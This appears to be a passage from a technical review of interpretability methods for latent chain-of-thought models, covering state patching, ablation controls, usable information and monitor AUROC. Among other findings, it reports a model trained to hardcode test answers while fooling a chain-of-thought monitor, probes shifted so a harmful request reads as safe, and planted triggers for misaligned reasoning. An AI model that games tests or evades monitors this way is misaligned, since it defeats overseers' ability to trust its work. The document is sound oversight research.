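$$\text{effect} = P\left(\tilde{y} = y_{\text{pred}} \mid h_t \leftarrow h_t^{\text{donor}}\right) - P\left(\tilde{y} = y_{\text{pred}} \mid h_t \leftarrow h_t^{\text{control}}\right)$$

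where $y_{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted answer, here 80. If 32 swaps out of 100 give the predicted answer and 4 control swaps do, the effect is 28 percentage points.

### Whether a state is needed, decodable or used

Removing or replacing a continuous state tests whether the model depends on it, and a decoder with proper controls tests whether the state contains the decoded content. Neither test shows that this content affects the model's behaviour. To show that, researchers have to predict how swapping the content will change the answer, then make the swap and check the result.

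Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, found continuous states that could be decoded but had no effect when patched. They trained a three-layer CODI model to take three numbers, multiply the first two and add 1, then multiply the result by the third number and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50. For 3, 4 and 2, the intermediate result is 13 and the answer is 27. The logit lens and probes found the intermediate result in all six continuous states. Liang and Pan then changed the second number in the prompt and patched in states from the original run, one position at a time. Patching the first state recovered the original answer in about 80% of cases and patching the second did so in about 70%, but patching any of the last four never recovered it.

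Better evidence of use comes from the researchers who had located CODI's first two intermediate results in its third and fifth states. Their model had one billion parameters. In a typical problem, a team of 3 recruits 5 members, and then each member recruits 2 more. The intermediate results are 8 and 16, and the answer is 24. When the researchers replaced the third or fifth state with an average of states from other problems with the same intermediate results, accuracy didn't change. Accuracy fell when the average came from problems with different intermediate results. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions.

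They also replaced the fifth state with an average state for a different second result. In the example, a state for 20 instead of 16 should change the answer from 24 to 28. The model gave the predicted answer at a modest rate, but much more often than after a random replacement. The test was demanding because the prompt still implied the original answer. In another experiment, they averaged away the numbers in the prompt, which left the model almost unable to answer. Restoring its continuous states brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. States from other problems with the same intermediate results worked equally well, while states with different results didn't help at all. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate results themselves, at least on templates with a fixed structure.

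### Zeroing one state at a time

*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests whether individual states are needed in a wider range of Coconut and CODI models, with up to four billion parameters. It sets one of the six states to zero and recomputes the rest. On GSM8K, the share of answers that changed (the flip rate) reached 10% to 20% or more in several models. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it mostly stayed below 10%. Coconut's answers generally changed more often than CODI's on the same base model, and stronger base models had lower flip rates. In several cases, zeroing a middle state had the largest effect.

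The paper also measures how a change at step $t$ affects what the model would answer at a later step $s$:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}} \,\|\, p^{(s)}_{\text{do}(t)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p^{(s)}$ is the model's probability distribution over the tokens of the correct answer, read out at step $s$, and KL measures how much the change alters that distribution. In models that reasoned in text, at least 60% of the total influence was between neighbouring steps. With six steps, five of the 15 possible pairs are neighbours, so an even spread would give 33%. The share was lower in the latent models, and in Coconut the strongest influence often ran from an early state to the last one.

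The paper interprets these as skip connections, in which information bypasses the states in between. But $W$ measures the total effect on the readout, so a change could instead pass through every intermediate state and only become visible in the answer distribution at the end. To test for a bypass, one would change the first state, hold the states in between at their original values, and check whether the last readout still changes.

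### Swaps and shortcuts in larger models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested Coconut on four models with seven to eight billion parameters and found that the models depended much less on the states. They swapped all five continuous states between questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and did the same with written chains. Swapping written chains lowered accuracy by 19 to 50 points, depending on the model, and changed 53% to 75% of answers. Swapping continuous states changed accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

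The states still had some effect. For Llama 3, accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0% after the swap, but 17.9% of the answers changed. Across the four models, 8% to 23% of answers changed, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the changes.

The comparison with text is also uneven. A written chain often states its answer, so a model given the chain from a different question can answer wrongly by copying that answer. Zhang and colleagues had trained the models on short logic puzzles, not on MMLU. The states may have contained little about the MMLU questions because the models had never learned to use them for such questions.

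One perturbation test used a probe trained to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The test shifted hidden vectors just far enough for the probe to rate a harmful request as safe, and counted a success if the model's response changed as intended. For Llama 3, the success rate was 50% for the written chain, 5% for the continuous states and 100% for all generated tokens. For Qwen 2.5, the rates were much closer, at 11.9% for written chains and 9.6% for continuous states. A test that changed the model's apparent personality showed a clearer gap in favour of text.

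These results show that the continuous states are a poor place to control refusals or personality. They provide little evidence about arithmetic, because the test never changed an intermediate result. The text condition also probably altered more positions, because a written chain usually has many more than five tokens.

Zhang and colleagues tested shortcuts by changing the training data. When they made C the correct option in about 75% of training questions, around 70% of the model's wrong answers on a balanced test were C, compared with about 30% after ordinary training. For HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles, they added passages related to the correct answer. The resulting model was right nearly 100% of the time when such a passage pointed to the correct answer, 13% of the time without one, and almost never when it pointed to a wrong answer.

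The model had clearly learned the shortcut. Errors due to it rose from 20% after the first round of training, which used only text, to nearly 100% from the second round, which introduced continuous states, onward. But continuous states weren't necessarily responsible, because the second round also gave the model more practice with the shortcut. Comparing this model with one trained for just as long on the same data, but with written chains, would separate the two explanations.

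### Edits that aim at an answer

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* studies Coconut and CODI on models with three to eight billion parameters and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Removing all the continuous states changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first changed 8.7%. Small edits to a single early state changed more answers. Rotating the state towards one from a similar solved problem changed 21.5%, and moving it one step in the direction that most increased the probability of the correct answer changed 24.1%. The second edit also made the correct answer about 2.8 times as likely on average.

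The gradient edit searches for a direction that favours a chosen answer, which may be why editing one state had more effect than deleting all of them. Its success shows that the state *can* influence the answer, but not that it normally does or that it encodes a reasoning step. The published comparison also lacks a random edit of the same size. When the paper used its edits to improve performance on test sets, accuracy rose by at most 1.8 points. If the edits changed as many answers on those sets, the gains and losses must have nearly cancelled out, or most changes must have been from one wrong answer to another.

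The paper also transplanted whole sequences of states between problems. Only 2.5% of answers changed, but the paper reports a "directional" rate of 48.3% and interprets this as the transfer of a reasoning plan. If the rate is the share of cases in which the donor's answer became more likely, it is close to chance. If it is the share of changed answers that matched the donor's, the transplant produced the donor's answer in only 1.2% of cases, compared with 28.5% for written chains (30% of the 95% that changed). Neither interpretation supports the claim that continuous states transfer plans better than text does.

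### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement disappears when the same models run on two tasks. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* removes every continuous state from models built on GPT-2. Coconut's accuracy barely changed on ProsQA but fell by 28 points on GSM8K.

| Study | Models | Task | Change to the states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | Coconut on GPT-2 | ProsQA | All removed | Accuracy 98.0% → 97.8% |
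| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | Coconut on GPT-2 | GSM8K | All removed | Accuracy 35.7% → 7.7% |
| *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* | CODI on GPT-2 | GSM8K | All removed | Accuracy 41.8% → 25.6% |
| *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* | Coconut and CODI, up to 4 billion parameters | GSM8K | One set to zero | 10–20% of answers changed, or more, in several models |
| Zhang and colleagues | Coconut, 7–8 billion parameters | MMLU | All swapped | 8–23% of answers changed |
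| *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* | Coconut and CODI, 3–8 billion parameters | Mainly arithmetic | All removed | 10.7% of answers changed |

Small models doing arithmetic depend on their continuous states the most. A larger model can probably do more of a school arithmetic problem in its layers, which would explain why stronger base models had lower flip rates. The studies also use different measures, and a flip rate counts changed answers even when accuracy stays the same. We therefore can't generalize from MMLU that latent tokens don't matter, or from GPT-2 on arithmetic that they guide reasoning.

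### Replacement vectors the model never meets

A change can damage the answer simply because the new vector is unlike anything the model has processed before. *The Weight of Silence* shows how large this problem can be. It trains a 14-billion-parameter model to choose chess moves after four continuous states, then tests six conditions on 100 positions, both before and after reinforcement learning:

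| What fills the four positions | Legal moves before | Legal moves after |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own states | 48% | 58% |
| One average state, repeated | 48% | 58% |
| Noise of the same size | 48% | 60% |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% | 57% |
| Embeddings of a padding token | 39% | 53% |
| Zeros | 1% | 9% |

Someone who had tried only zeros would have concluded that the model relied heavily on its states. The average state and the noise contain nothing about the board, yet they did no harm. (The states might still influence which legal move the model picks.)

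*Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* uses zeros for its main results and acknowledges this risk. It compares zeros with five other replacements based on averages and noise, and finds similar patterns across the steps. The published comparison covers only CODI on Llama, so it offers less reassurance about the Coconut results.

The best control is a real state from another problem, since the model can process it normally. *CALR* (2026) distinguishes interventions that change the content but keep the channel working, such as swapping in another problem's states or giving every problem the same fixed sequence, from those that disrupt the channel, such as random states and deletion. Averaged states can also be a poor control, because the midpoint between a state for 30 and a state for 40 may be a vector that the model never produces.

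Replacing a continuous state with uninformative content is easier to interpret when accuracy stays about the same than when it drops. One replacement that preserves accuracy is enough to show that the original content wasn't necessary for that accuracy, but one that lowers accuracy isn't enough to show that the content was necessary. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) tests four models that use latent tokens to reason about images, and for each finds at least one uninformative replacement that leaves accuracy about the same.

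### Repair and effects spread over several states

If Carmen's answer stays at 70 after the swap, the model may have recomputed the original 30 from the question in later states. To check, the researcher can decode those states and see whether 30 reappears. If it does, the researcher can insert the donor's 40 at those positions as well. If the answer then changes to 80, the model had been restoring the 30 after the first swap.

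Several states can also hold copies of the same number from the start. When Liang and Pan let the answer position read only one state, any of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. But restoring the third or fourth alone had recovered nothing when the earlier states still held the wrong value. The model could use those later copies but probably followed the earlier ones when they conflicted, which changing one state at a time would not reveal.

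*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* therefore patches states both singly and together. It runs the model on one problem, then inserts states from that run while the model processes another problem with a different answer. The score is the share of the original behaviour that returns:

$$\mathrm{IE} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{patched}}}{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

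Each $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average distance from the original output distribution, so a score of 1 means full recovery and 0 means none. On GSM8K, single states recovered little in Coconut and CODI, but all the states together recovered more than any other group of positions tested, including the whole prompt. The states recovered nothing on ProsQA.

Removing every state isn't enough to show whether the model normally uses them, because it may switch to another way of finding the answer. One version of Coconut, trained with its stages partly out of order, scored 30.8% on GSM8K with its states and 39.1% without them. It evidently had a better method that it didn't use when the states were present. It is therefore useful to also test the model with states that have the wrong content. If the model normally uses its states, these should lead it to wrong answers, even if it could manage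 without any states.

### Random directions and failed instruments

A large enough change to a continuous state, in almost any direction, can change the model's answer. To test for this, *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* finds the directions in each state to which the model's error is most sensitive, then removes or amplifies the part of the state that lies along them. As a control, it does the same with an equal number of random directions. On GSM8K, removing the sensitive directions lowered accuracy in every model, while removing random ones had no effect. But amplifying the sensitive directions changed answers about as often as amplifying random ones, so the amplification results provide little evidence of what the sensitive directions encode.

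On ProsQA, removing the sensitive directions did no harm, but strongly amplifying them in Coconut changed significantly more answers than amplifying random ones. A strong enough intervention on a state can therefore influence the model's answer even if the model doesn't need that state. The control should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions, because a state may have a larger component along one set of directions than the other.

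Checking whether an intervention produces the predicted answer gives further protection, since random damage rarely produces one particular number. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) applies this test to numbers in a model's ordinary hidden states. Patching in a complete representation of a number made the model write that number 79.9% of the time. A random change of natural size, taken from unrelated numbers, produced a chosen alternative 8.9% of the time.

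When an intervention has no effect, the researcher also has to check that it could have had one. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) steers hidden states during written reasoning towards a different answer. The paper first tests the method at the position where the model gives its answer, where it should have worked if it worked anywhere. Steering there changed none of 400 answers, so the paper treats its steering results as uninterpretable, not as evidence that the states were unimportant. For continuous states, a comparable check would be to patch the position just before the answer and confirm that the donor's answer appears.

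## Measuring text and continuous states on the same scale

One measure that works for both sentences and vectors is to change part of a trace and count how many answers change. Most other measures need a decoder to work on continuous states, and their scores then depend partly on the decoder.

| Measure | Written reasoning | Continuous states | What to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability rating | Directly | Only through a decoder | Grader, grading prompt, format of the text |
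| Completeness rating | Directly | Only through a decoder | Grader, list of required steps |
| Simulatability | Directly | Through a decoder, or directly if the reader takes vectors | Reader, questions, reader's accuracy without the trace |
| Decoder accuracy | Not at all | Directly | Reference steps, matching rule, number of candidates searched |
| Intervention effect | Directly | Directly | Share of the trace that changes, source of the replacement |
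| Monitor AUROC | Directly | Directly with a probe, through a decoder with a monitor that reads text | Behaviour, questions, positions the monitor reads, its training data |

Text has no direct counterpart to decoder accuracy because people can read it without a decoder. The nearest equivalent is to search the written chain for the same reference steps, using the same matching rule. Comparisons between latent models also need care, because a model with more decodable steps can be less accurate on the task. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* reports that the logit lens found more of the reference intermediate results in its control model, which has no latent feedback, than in CODI, although the control solved only 26.4% of GSM8K problems, compared with 41.8% for CODI.

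Even when a measure applies directly to both text and continuous states, the scores may not be comparable. GSM8K's test problems take 3.26 written steps on average, while CODI always produces six continuous states, so one state corresponds to roughly half a step. Deleting an equation therefore removes more of the reasoning than zeroing a state. Measuring the effect of an intervention also doesn't involve a reader, so it doesn't show whether anyone could have noticed the step that mattered. Du and colleagues found that even in plain text, readers could identify such steps reasonably well in incorrect responses but hardly at all in correct ones.

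Researchers can also convert text to vectors, because written tokens have hidden states too. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* does this to measure how similar text and continuous states are, but similarity doesn't measure how much a reader learns from either. To measure that, researchers could train the same kind of probe on both sets of vectors and compare what each probe can predict.

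### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define how much a limited reader can learn from any kind of evidence. Let $R$ be the trace, $Y$ the thing the reader has to predict, and $\mathcal{V}$ the class of readers that the researcher allows, such as all linear probes. Then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[r](y)\right], \qquad I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid R)$$

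Here $f[r](y)$ is the probability that reader $f$ gives to the true value $y$ after seeing trace $r$, and the infimum picks the best reader in the class. $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the same quantity for readers who see no trace. The formula is the same, and its result is in bits, whether $r$ is a sentence or a list of vectors.

Suppose a model has four equally likely outputs. Without the trace, a reader can only give each one a probability of 0.25, which leaves $-\log_2 0.25 = 2$ bits of uncertainty. If the reader sees the trace and always gives the right output a probability of 0.8, then $-\log_2 0.8 = 0.32$ bits remain, so the trace has supplied 1.68 bits.

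A reader that is right only 80% of the time learns much less. If it assigns a probability of 0.8 to the output it considers most likely and splits the other 0.2 evenly among the rest, its uncertainty is 0.32 bits when it is right and 3.91 bits when it is wrong. The average is 1.04 bits, so the trace has supplied only 0.96 bits.

The number of bits depends on the reader's confidence as well as its accuracy. In the 1.68-bit case, the reader always ranks the right output first, so it could have been certain without ever being wrong. If the class includes readers that can rescale their confidence, the best one gets all 2 bits. AUROC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores.

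Xu and colleagues require every class of readers to include some that ignore the trace, so usable information can't be negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can be negative for a single question. For example, if a misleading trace lowers the probability a reader gives the right output from 0.25 to 0.05, the reader loses 2.32 bits.

### How the reader changes the ranking

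Xu and colleagues use encrypted messages to explain why a reader class is needed. In classical information theory, an intercepted message contains as much information about an opponent's plans before decryption as after it, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader who can't decrypt the message learns almost nothing from it. Decryption therefore creates usable information without adding anything new about the plans.

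*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a vector can encode something so nonlinearly that its total information is high but its usable information is low. A decoder that undoes the encoding raises the usable information in a continuous state, so the description of the reader should include the decoder.

In this constructed example, changing the reader reverses the ranking of two traces. The model again has four equally likely outputs, and each cell gives the probability the reader assigns to the correct one.

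| Reader | Written chain | Continuous states |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that reads text | 0.8 (1.68 bits) | 0.5 (1.00 bits) |
| Linear probe that reads vectors | 0.4 (0.68 bits) | 0.9 (1.85 bits) |

The language model receives the continuous states as logit-lens text, which omits much of their content. The probe receives the written chain as the average of its token embeddings, which discards the word order. The written chain would rank as more legible than the continuous states if only the language model were used, and as less legible if only the probe were used. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) raises the same concern about ranking two representations with a single probe. A comparison should therefore apply at least one reader of each kind to both forms.

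Using the most powerful reader available doesn't solve the problem. Usable information becomes ordinary mutual information when the reader has no limits. *Pareto Probing* (2020) cites an argument that a model's representation of a sentence then contains as much information about a linguistic task as the sentence itself, whatever the model has learned. An unlimited reader of continuous states could likewise recover the prompt and work out the answer from scratch.

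Even a limited reader can predict a lot from the question, or copy an answer that the trace states. The relevant quantity is what the trace adds to a baseline $B$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid B, R)$$

*Conditional probing* (2021) estimates this kind of difference with two probes. One receives the baseline and the representation, and the other receives the baseline and a vector of zeros, so their inputs are the same size. *REV* (2022) applies the idea to written explanations. Its baseline is an empty explanation that gives the answer without any reasoning. For the problem about John's books, $B$ could be the question plus "the answer is 60". A chain would then get credit only for what it adds to the question and answer.

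Estimates require training readers on some questions and testing them on others. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on the error, but it is loose. Suppose readers always assign the true output a probability of at least 1%. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, one term of the limit is then 1.1 bits, more than half of the 2 bits in the example. Resampling the test questions gives a more realistic confidence interval.

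### Missing information and failed extraction

A low score can mean that the trace lacks the information or that the reader failed to extract it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, treat these as separate limits on a monitor. They write $X$ for the prompt, $Z$ for the chain, $O$ for the output and $Y$ for the attribute that the monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats its tests. Even an ideal monitor can gain accuracy from the chain only if the chain contains information about the attribute that the prompt lacks:

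$$0 \le \mathrm{Acc}(X, Z) - \mathrm{Acc}(X) \le \sqrt{2\, I(Y; Z \mid X)}$$

The paper's appendix calculates the minimum information needed for a given accuracy. If the prompt leaves a yes/no attribute as uncertain as a coin toss, the chain must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90% and 0.919 bits for 99%.

A real monitor has further errors. In their model, the monitor uses the chain to predict the output, with probabilities $q$, and then judges that output, with probabilities $v$. The correct probabilities are $\pi$ and $g$. The divergence between the real monitor's predictions and the ideal monitor's is at most

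$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(O \mid X,Z) \,\|\, q(O \mid X,Z)\big)\right]}_{\text{information gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(g(Y \mid X,O) \,\|\, v(Y \mid X,O)\big)\right]}_{\text{elicitation error}}$$

Despite its name, the information gap measures how badly the monitor predicts the output from what the chain contains, not how much information is missing from the chain.

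Suppose a latent model wrongly calculates that John has 1,000 pages to write and answers 50, and a monitor must detect the error from the states. If the states don't contain the 1,000, the information is missing. If they contain it but the decoder writes 1,200, the monitor predicts an answer of 60, which is an information gap. If the monitor correctly predicts 50 but judges that answer correct, that is elicitation error. A better decoder helps only with the information gap.

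Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate for current models that reason in text, because these models are poor at hiding their reasoning in a code. With continuous states, a weak decoder could easily make the information gap larger. Having the model itself predict the output removes the gap. For a latent model, this just means letting it continue from its states to its answer, but a person learns nothing about the states this way.

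A model's chain of thought can be rated perfectly readable even when it fools a monitor. Anwar and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on programming problems, rewarding it for passing two visible tests, which it could do by hardcoding the answers, and for convincing a monitor that it wasn't cheating. The model learned to fool the monitor, and its chains of thought scored 4.000 out of 4 for readability but 1.665 for completeness. Adding a reward for chains that were informative about the output raised completeness to 2.600 and left readability almost unchanged at 3.987.

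Formulas based on ordinary mutual information don't work for continuous states. Coconut computes its states deterministically from the prompt, so $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is zero. An ideal monitor would gain nothing from the states because it could reproduce them from the prompt. The same is true of a written chain if the model always picks the most probable token, so the same model's chains would count as uninformative under greedy decoding and informative under sampling. Anwar and colleagues also define a conditional form of usable information in their appendix, which avoids the problem because a limited monitor can't reproduce the model's computation.

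### Written and latent reasoning in one experiment

Ferreira and colleagues compared monitors across four versions of Llama-3.2-1B: one that answers immediately, one that writes a chain of thought, CODI and SIM-CoT. The tasks were GSM8K, with chains that contain only equations, and ECQA, which has common-sense multiple-choice questions. They added a sentence to each prompt in which the user suggests the correct answer. They counted a model as relying on this hint if it gave the correct answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

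It is harder to detect whether a model relied on a hint when the hint is correct. In mathematics, the latent models almost never chose a randomly selected wrong answer without a hint, so a monitor could detect reliance on a wrong hint by checking whether the answer matched it. With correct hints, the monitor has to distinguish a model that needed the hint from one that would have been right anyway.

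The latent models did not initially follow such hints. On GSM8K, a correct hint lowered CODI's accuracy from 55.5% to 30.7%. The team therefore fine-tuned all four versions on prompts with hints, which raised accuracy to between 93% and 100% with a hint and hardly changed it without one. They saved checkpoints as reliance on hints grew and tested every monitor on each checkpoint.

No monitor was given the model's answer to the unhinted question. The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. Qwen3-14B was prompted to judge the written chains, and a fine-tuned language model used the question, the answer and any written chain or decoded text. A probe used the activations at the answer tokens. The table gives average AUROC for mathematics and then for common-sense questions. These averages were calculated from the published scores on new data and the changes from the original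 data.

| Monitor | No reasoning | Written chain | CODI | SIM-CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matches hint | 0.74 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.56 | 0.62 / 0.59 | 0.63 / 0.57 |
| Prompted Qwen3-14B | – | 0.88 / 0.67 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned reader, visible text | 0.87 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.68 | 0.81 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Fine-tuned reader, logit-lens text added | – | – | 0.89 / 0.77 | 0.89 / 0.77 |
| Fine-tuned reader, SIM-CoT decoder text added | – | – | – | 0.83 / 0.80 |
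| Probe on answer tokens | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.90 / 0.78 |

In mathematics, logit-lens text raised the fine-tuned reader's score on both latent models from 0.81 to 0.89, close to the 0.92 for written chains. It did not help on the common-sense questions, where the lens mostly returned fragments and filler words.

SIM-CoT's own decoder added almost nothing on either task, even though training had matched each state to a written step. On a problem about ice cream and milk, it produced "2\*2=4" once and "4\*0.5=2" five times. On the common-sense questions, its output collapsed completely. It produced variations on "People tend to go to a vacation in a house" both for a question about where the United States keeps its gold reserve and for one about where to find fish for sale. Training a decoder on written steps therefore doesn't guarantee that its output will be informative.

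The written chains were useful in mathematics because they often contradicted the answer. In one case, the chain worked out 80 and the model then answered 60. The answer contradicted the last calculation in 79% of cases with hint reliance and 4% of cases without it. For the common-sense questions, the equivalent was a chain that never mentioned the chosen option, which happened in 26% and 7% of cases. A monitor that checked only for such mismatches would have an AUROC of

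$$\frac{1 + 0.79 - 0.04}{2} = 0.875 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1 + 0.26 - 0.07}{2} = 0.595$$

In mathematics, this is about as good as Qwen3-14B reading the whole chain. Ferreira and colleagues confirmed that mismatches matter by pairing each hint-reliant answer to a common-sense question with a chain from another question chosen at random. The fine-tuned reader's score rose from 0.68 to 0.82.

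A mismatch also suggests that the chain did not determine the answer. The model calculated one number, then copied another from the prompt. Monitors did well on the written mathematics partly because the model's answer did not follow from its reasoning, so a high AUROC here is compatible with low causal relevance. A model that adjusted its equations to fit the hint would be harder to detect.

### Results on new data

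Ferreira and colleagues then applied the same monitors to SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, and SIQA, a set of questions about social situations. They conclude that monitorability largely carries over in mathematics but not in question answering.

The benefit of the logit lens nearly disappeared on SVAMP. The fine-tuned reader scored 0.83 for CODI with logit-lens text and 0.81 without it. For SIM-CoT, it scored 0.79 with the text and 0.78 without it. It still scored 0.89 on written chains. The reader may have learned which decoded tokens accompany hint reliance on GSM8K without learning anything more general about the states.

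On SIQA, the answer-token probe's score fell from 0.91 to 0.74 for CODI and from 0.78 to 0.53, close to chance, for SIM-CoT. The score fell much less for the version that wrote a chain of thought (0.81 to 0.76) and the one that didn't reason (0.94 to 0.88). So the latent models were harder to monitor on unfamiliar questions, even with access to their activations. This is an exception to the paper's overall finding that the task and the monitor's access matter more than the form of reasoning.

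### What a probe on the answer measures

The answer-token probe was the most consistent monitor in the experiment, but it doesn't measure the legibility of a trace. It scored 0.91 and 0.94 on the version of the model that had no trace.

It may have detected how hard each question was for the model. In the later checkpoints, the models almost always gave the hinted answer, which was correct, so they counted as relying on the hint mainly on questions they would have got wrong without it. A monitor that can estimate difficulty, or the model's confidence, will score well without detecting the hint's influence. This would also explain how the fine-tuned reader reached 0.87 in mathematics from the question and answer alone.

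Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, provide evidence for this explanation. They turned off reasoning in four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters and asked them to judge in one token who was in the wrong in a personal conflict. A hint favoured one answer, and the monitor had to detect whether the hint had changed the model's choice. One baseline used only the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers. If the model only slightly preferred the hinted answer, it had probably preferred the other one before seeing the hint. This baseline had an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96.

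Monitors trained on the models' original activations scored 0.96 to 0.98. When the same model reread the finished conversation in a different format or with an extra system prompt, the best of these monitors scored at most 0.014 lower. Confidence didn't fully explain these results. The log-probability baseline scored up to 0.275 lower on questions where paraphrasing changed whether the hint mattered, and the original activations were more useful on those questions.

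To measure what can be read from the trace itself, Ferreira and colleagues ran a version of their experiment in which the fine-tuned reader and the probe had access only to the reasoning. In mathematics, the text reader mostly beat the probe on written chains, while the probe beat the reader of logit-lens text on continuous states. Comparing the two formats with text readers alone would therefore understate what the continuous states contain. On common-sense questions, the probe had some advantage, but scores were generally lower.

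*Ulterior Motives* (2026) also trains probes on continuous states, in a Coconut-style model with planted triggers for misaligned reasoning. The probes detected the misaligned reasoning even when the output looked harmless, and the signal was concentrated in the early states. These probes still need a baseline from the question, since a continuous state can encode the question's difficulty as easily as an answer token can.

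Both experiments also trained the models to show the behaviour the monitors had to find. In the mathematics data that Ferreira and colleagues used for fine-tuning, 80% of the prompts contained a correct hint, which rewards copying it. This may have produced the frequent mismatches between chain and answer. A model that learned to copy hints in ordinary training might build the hint into its reasoning instead. Testing checkpoints that rely on hints to different degrees shows how scores vary with reliance, but every checkpoint acquired that reliance in the same way.

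The common-sense results have another problem. Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that latent models don't need their continuous states for common-sense questions, so the states may have contained little to find.

### A matched comparison

These problems suggest a protocol for comparing written and latent reasoning:

1. Start every model from the same base and train it on the same questions and written solutions for the same number of passes. Ferreira and colleagues used one base model, but for mathematics their written-chain model had three passes over the data and the latent models had ten. Add a model that answers immediately and one with placeholder tokens but no feedback, to show what the monitor can detect without latent reasoning.

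2. Match accuracy without hints, for example by choosing an earlier checkpoint of the stronger model. After fine-tuning, the written-chain model solved 59.5% of GSM8K problems and the latent models about 54.5%. A weaker model needs the hint on more questions, including easier ones, which changes what the monitor has to detect. The models should also rely on hints equally often, and each must need its trace for the task.

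3. Give monitors the same levels of access. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) distinguishes monitors by whether they see the chain, the action or all messages. For this comparison, the levels should be the question and answer, then the trace as text, then the activations at the trace, and finally the activations at the answer. The gain from adding the trace to the question and answer is the result of interest. Ferreira and colleagues don't report a monitor that sees only the question and answer for the written-chain model, so it is unclear how much of its 0.92 came from the chain.

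4. Give readers the same budget, which includes their size, the number of labelled examples and the length of the input. The logit-lens text listed ten tokens at each of seven positions, considerably more than a short chain of equations. If a decoder has its own training data, that counts towards the budget too. Use a text reader and a probe on both forms, and report the usable information for each.

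5. Intervene on one reasoning step at a time. In text, this means replacing one equation with an equation from another problem. In a latent model, it means replacing every state that carries the corresponding result, which may be more than one. In both cases, predict the new answer beforehand and count how often the model gives it.

Some of these conditions conflict. Models given equal training usually differ in accuracy, and stopping one early to equalise accuracy gives it less training. Researchers can run the comparison twice, once with equal training and once with equal accuracy. If written reasoning scores higher on legibility with equal training but not with equal accuracy, the difference may come from how well the models solve the problems rather than from how legible their traces are.

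## Reporting a result and tracking it across models

After running a matched comparison, a researcher has to decide what to claim from it. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 is evidence that a trace contains certain information, but readers may take it as evidence that the trace is faithful or that a monitor would catch misbehaviour. In their paper on chain-of-thought oversight, Li and colleagues treat faithfulness and monitorability as separate properties, and propose that every such claim come with a short form listing the evidence for it.

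### The licensing statement

They call the form a *licensing statement*. The researcher first names the property, defines it, and lists the models and cases tested. The researcher then states what they could see. Li and colleagues distinguish four tiers of access: the model's internal activations, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a provider's summary, and the explanation that an interface shows to users. Finally, the researcher lists the links the claim depends on: from the model's computation to the trace, from the trace to the output, and from both to a monitor's verdict. The researcher marks each link as supported by a test, tested but unsupported, or assumed.

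A conclusion is *licensed* if tests support every link it needs. It is *not licensed* if any link is unsupported. It is *conditionally licensed* if some links are assumed and none is unsupported, and the statement should then explain how someone could test the assumed links.

### A jury that misjudged the reasoning

Two case studies illustrate why Li and colleagues want separate evidence for each link. In one, DeepSeek-14B, an open reasoning model, analysed 200 pieces of code for security flaws. The team trained linear probes on the model's activations to detect whether its written analysis contained a given step, such as tracing data through the program. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.98. But the team recorded the activations while the model reread its finished text, and classifiers given only the text did about as well. The scores therefore show that the activations reflected what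 the model was reading, not that the model had used those steps to reach its verdict.

An intervention gave better evidence. The team took the direction a probe used to detect the step of identifying a vulnerability, and held the activations at their average value along that direction while the model wrote a new analysis. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for each of five random directions. Those 15 changes were 42% of the 36 cases in which both verdicts were readable. The p-value was 0.051, which is modest evidence that the direction affects the verdict.

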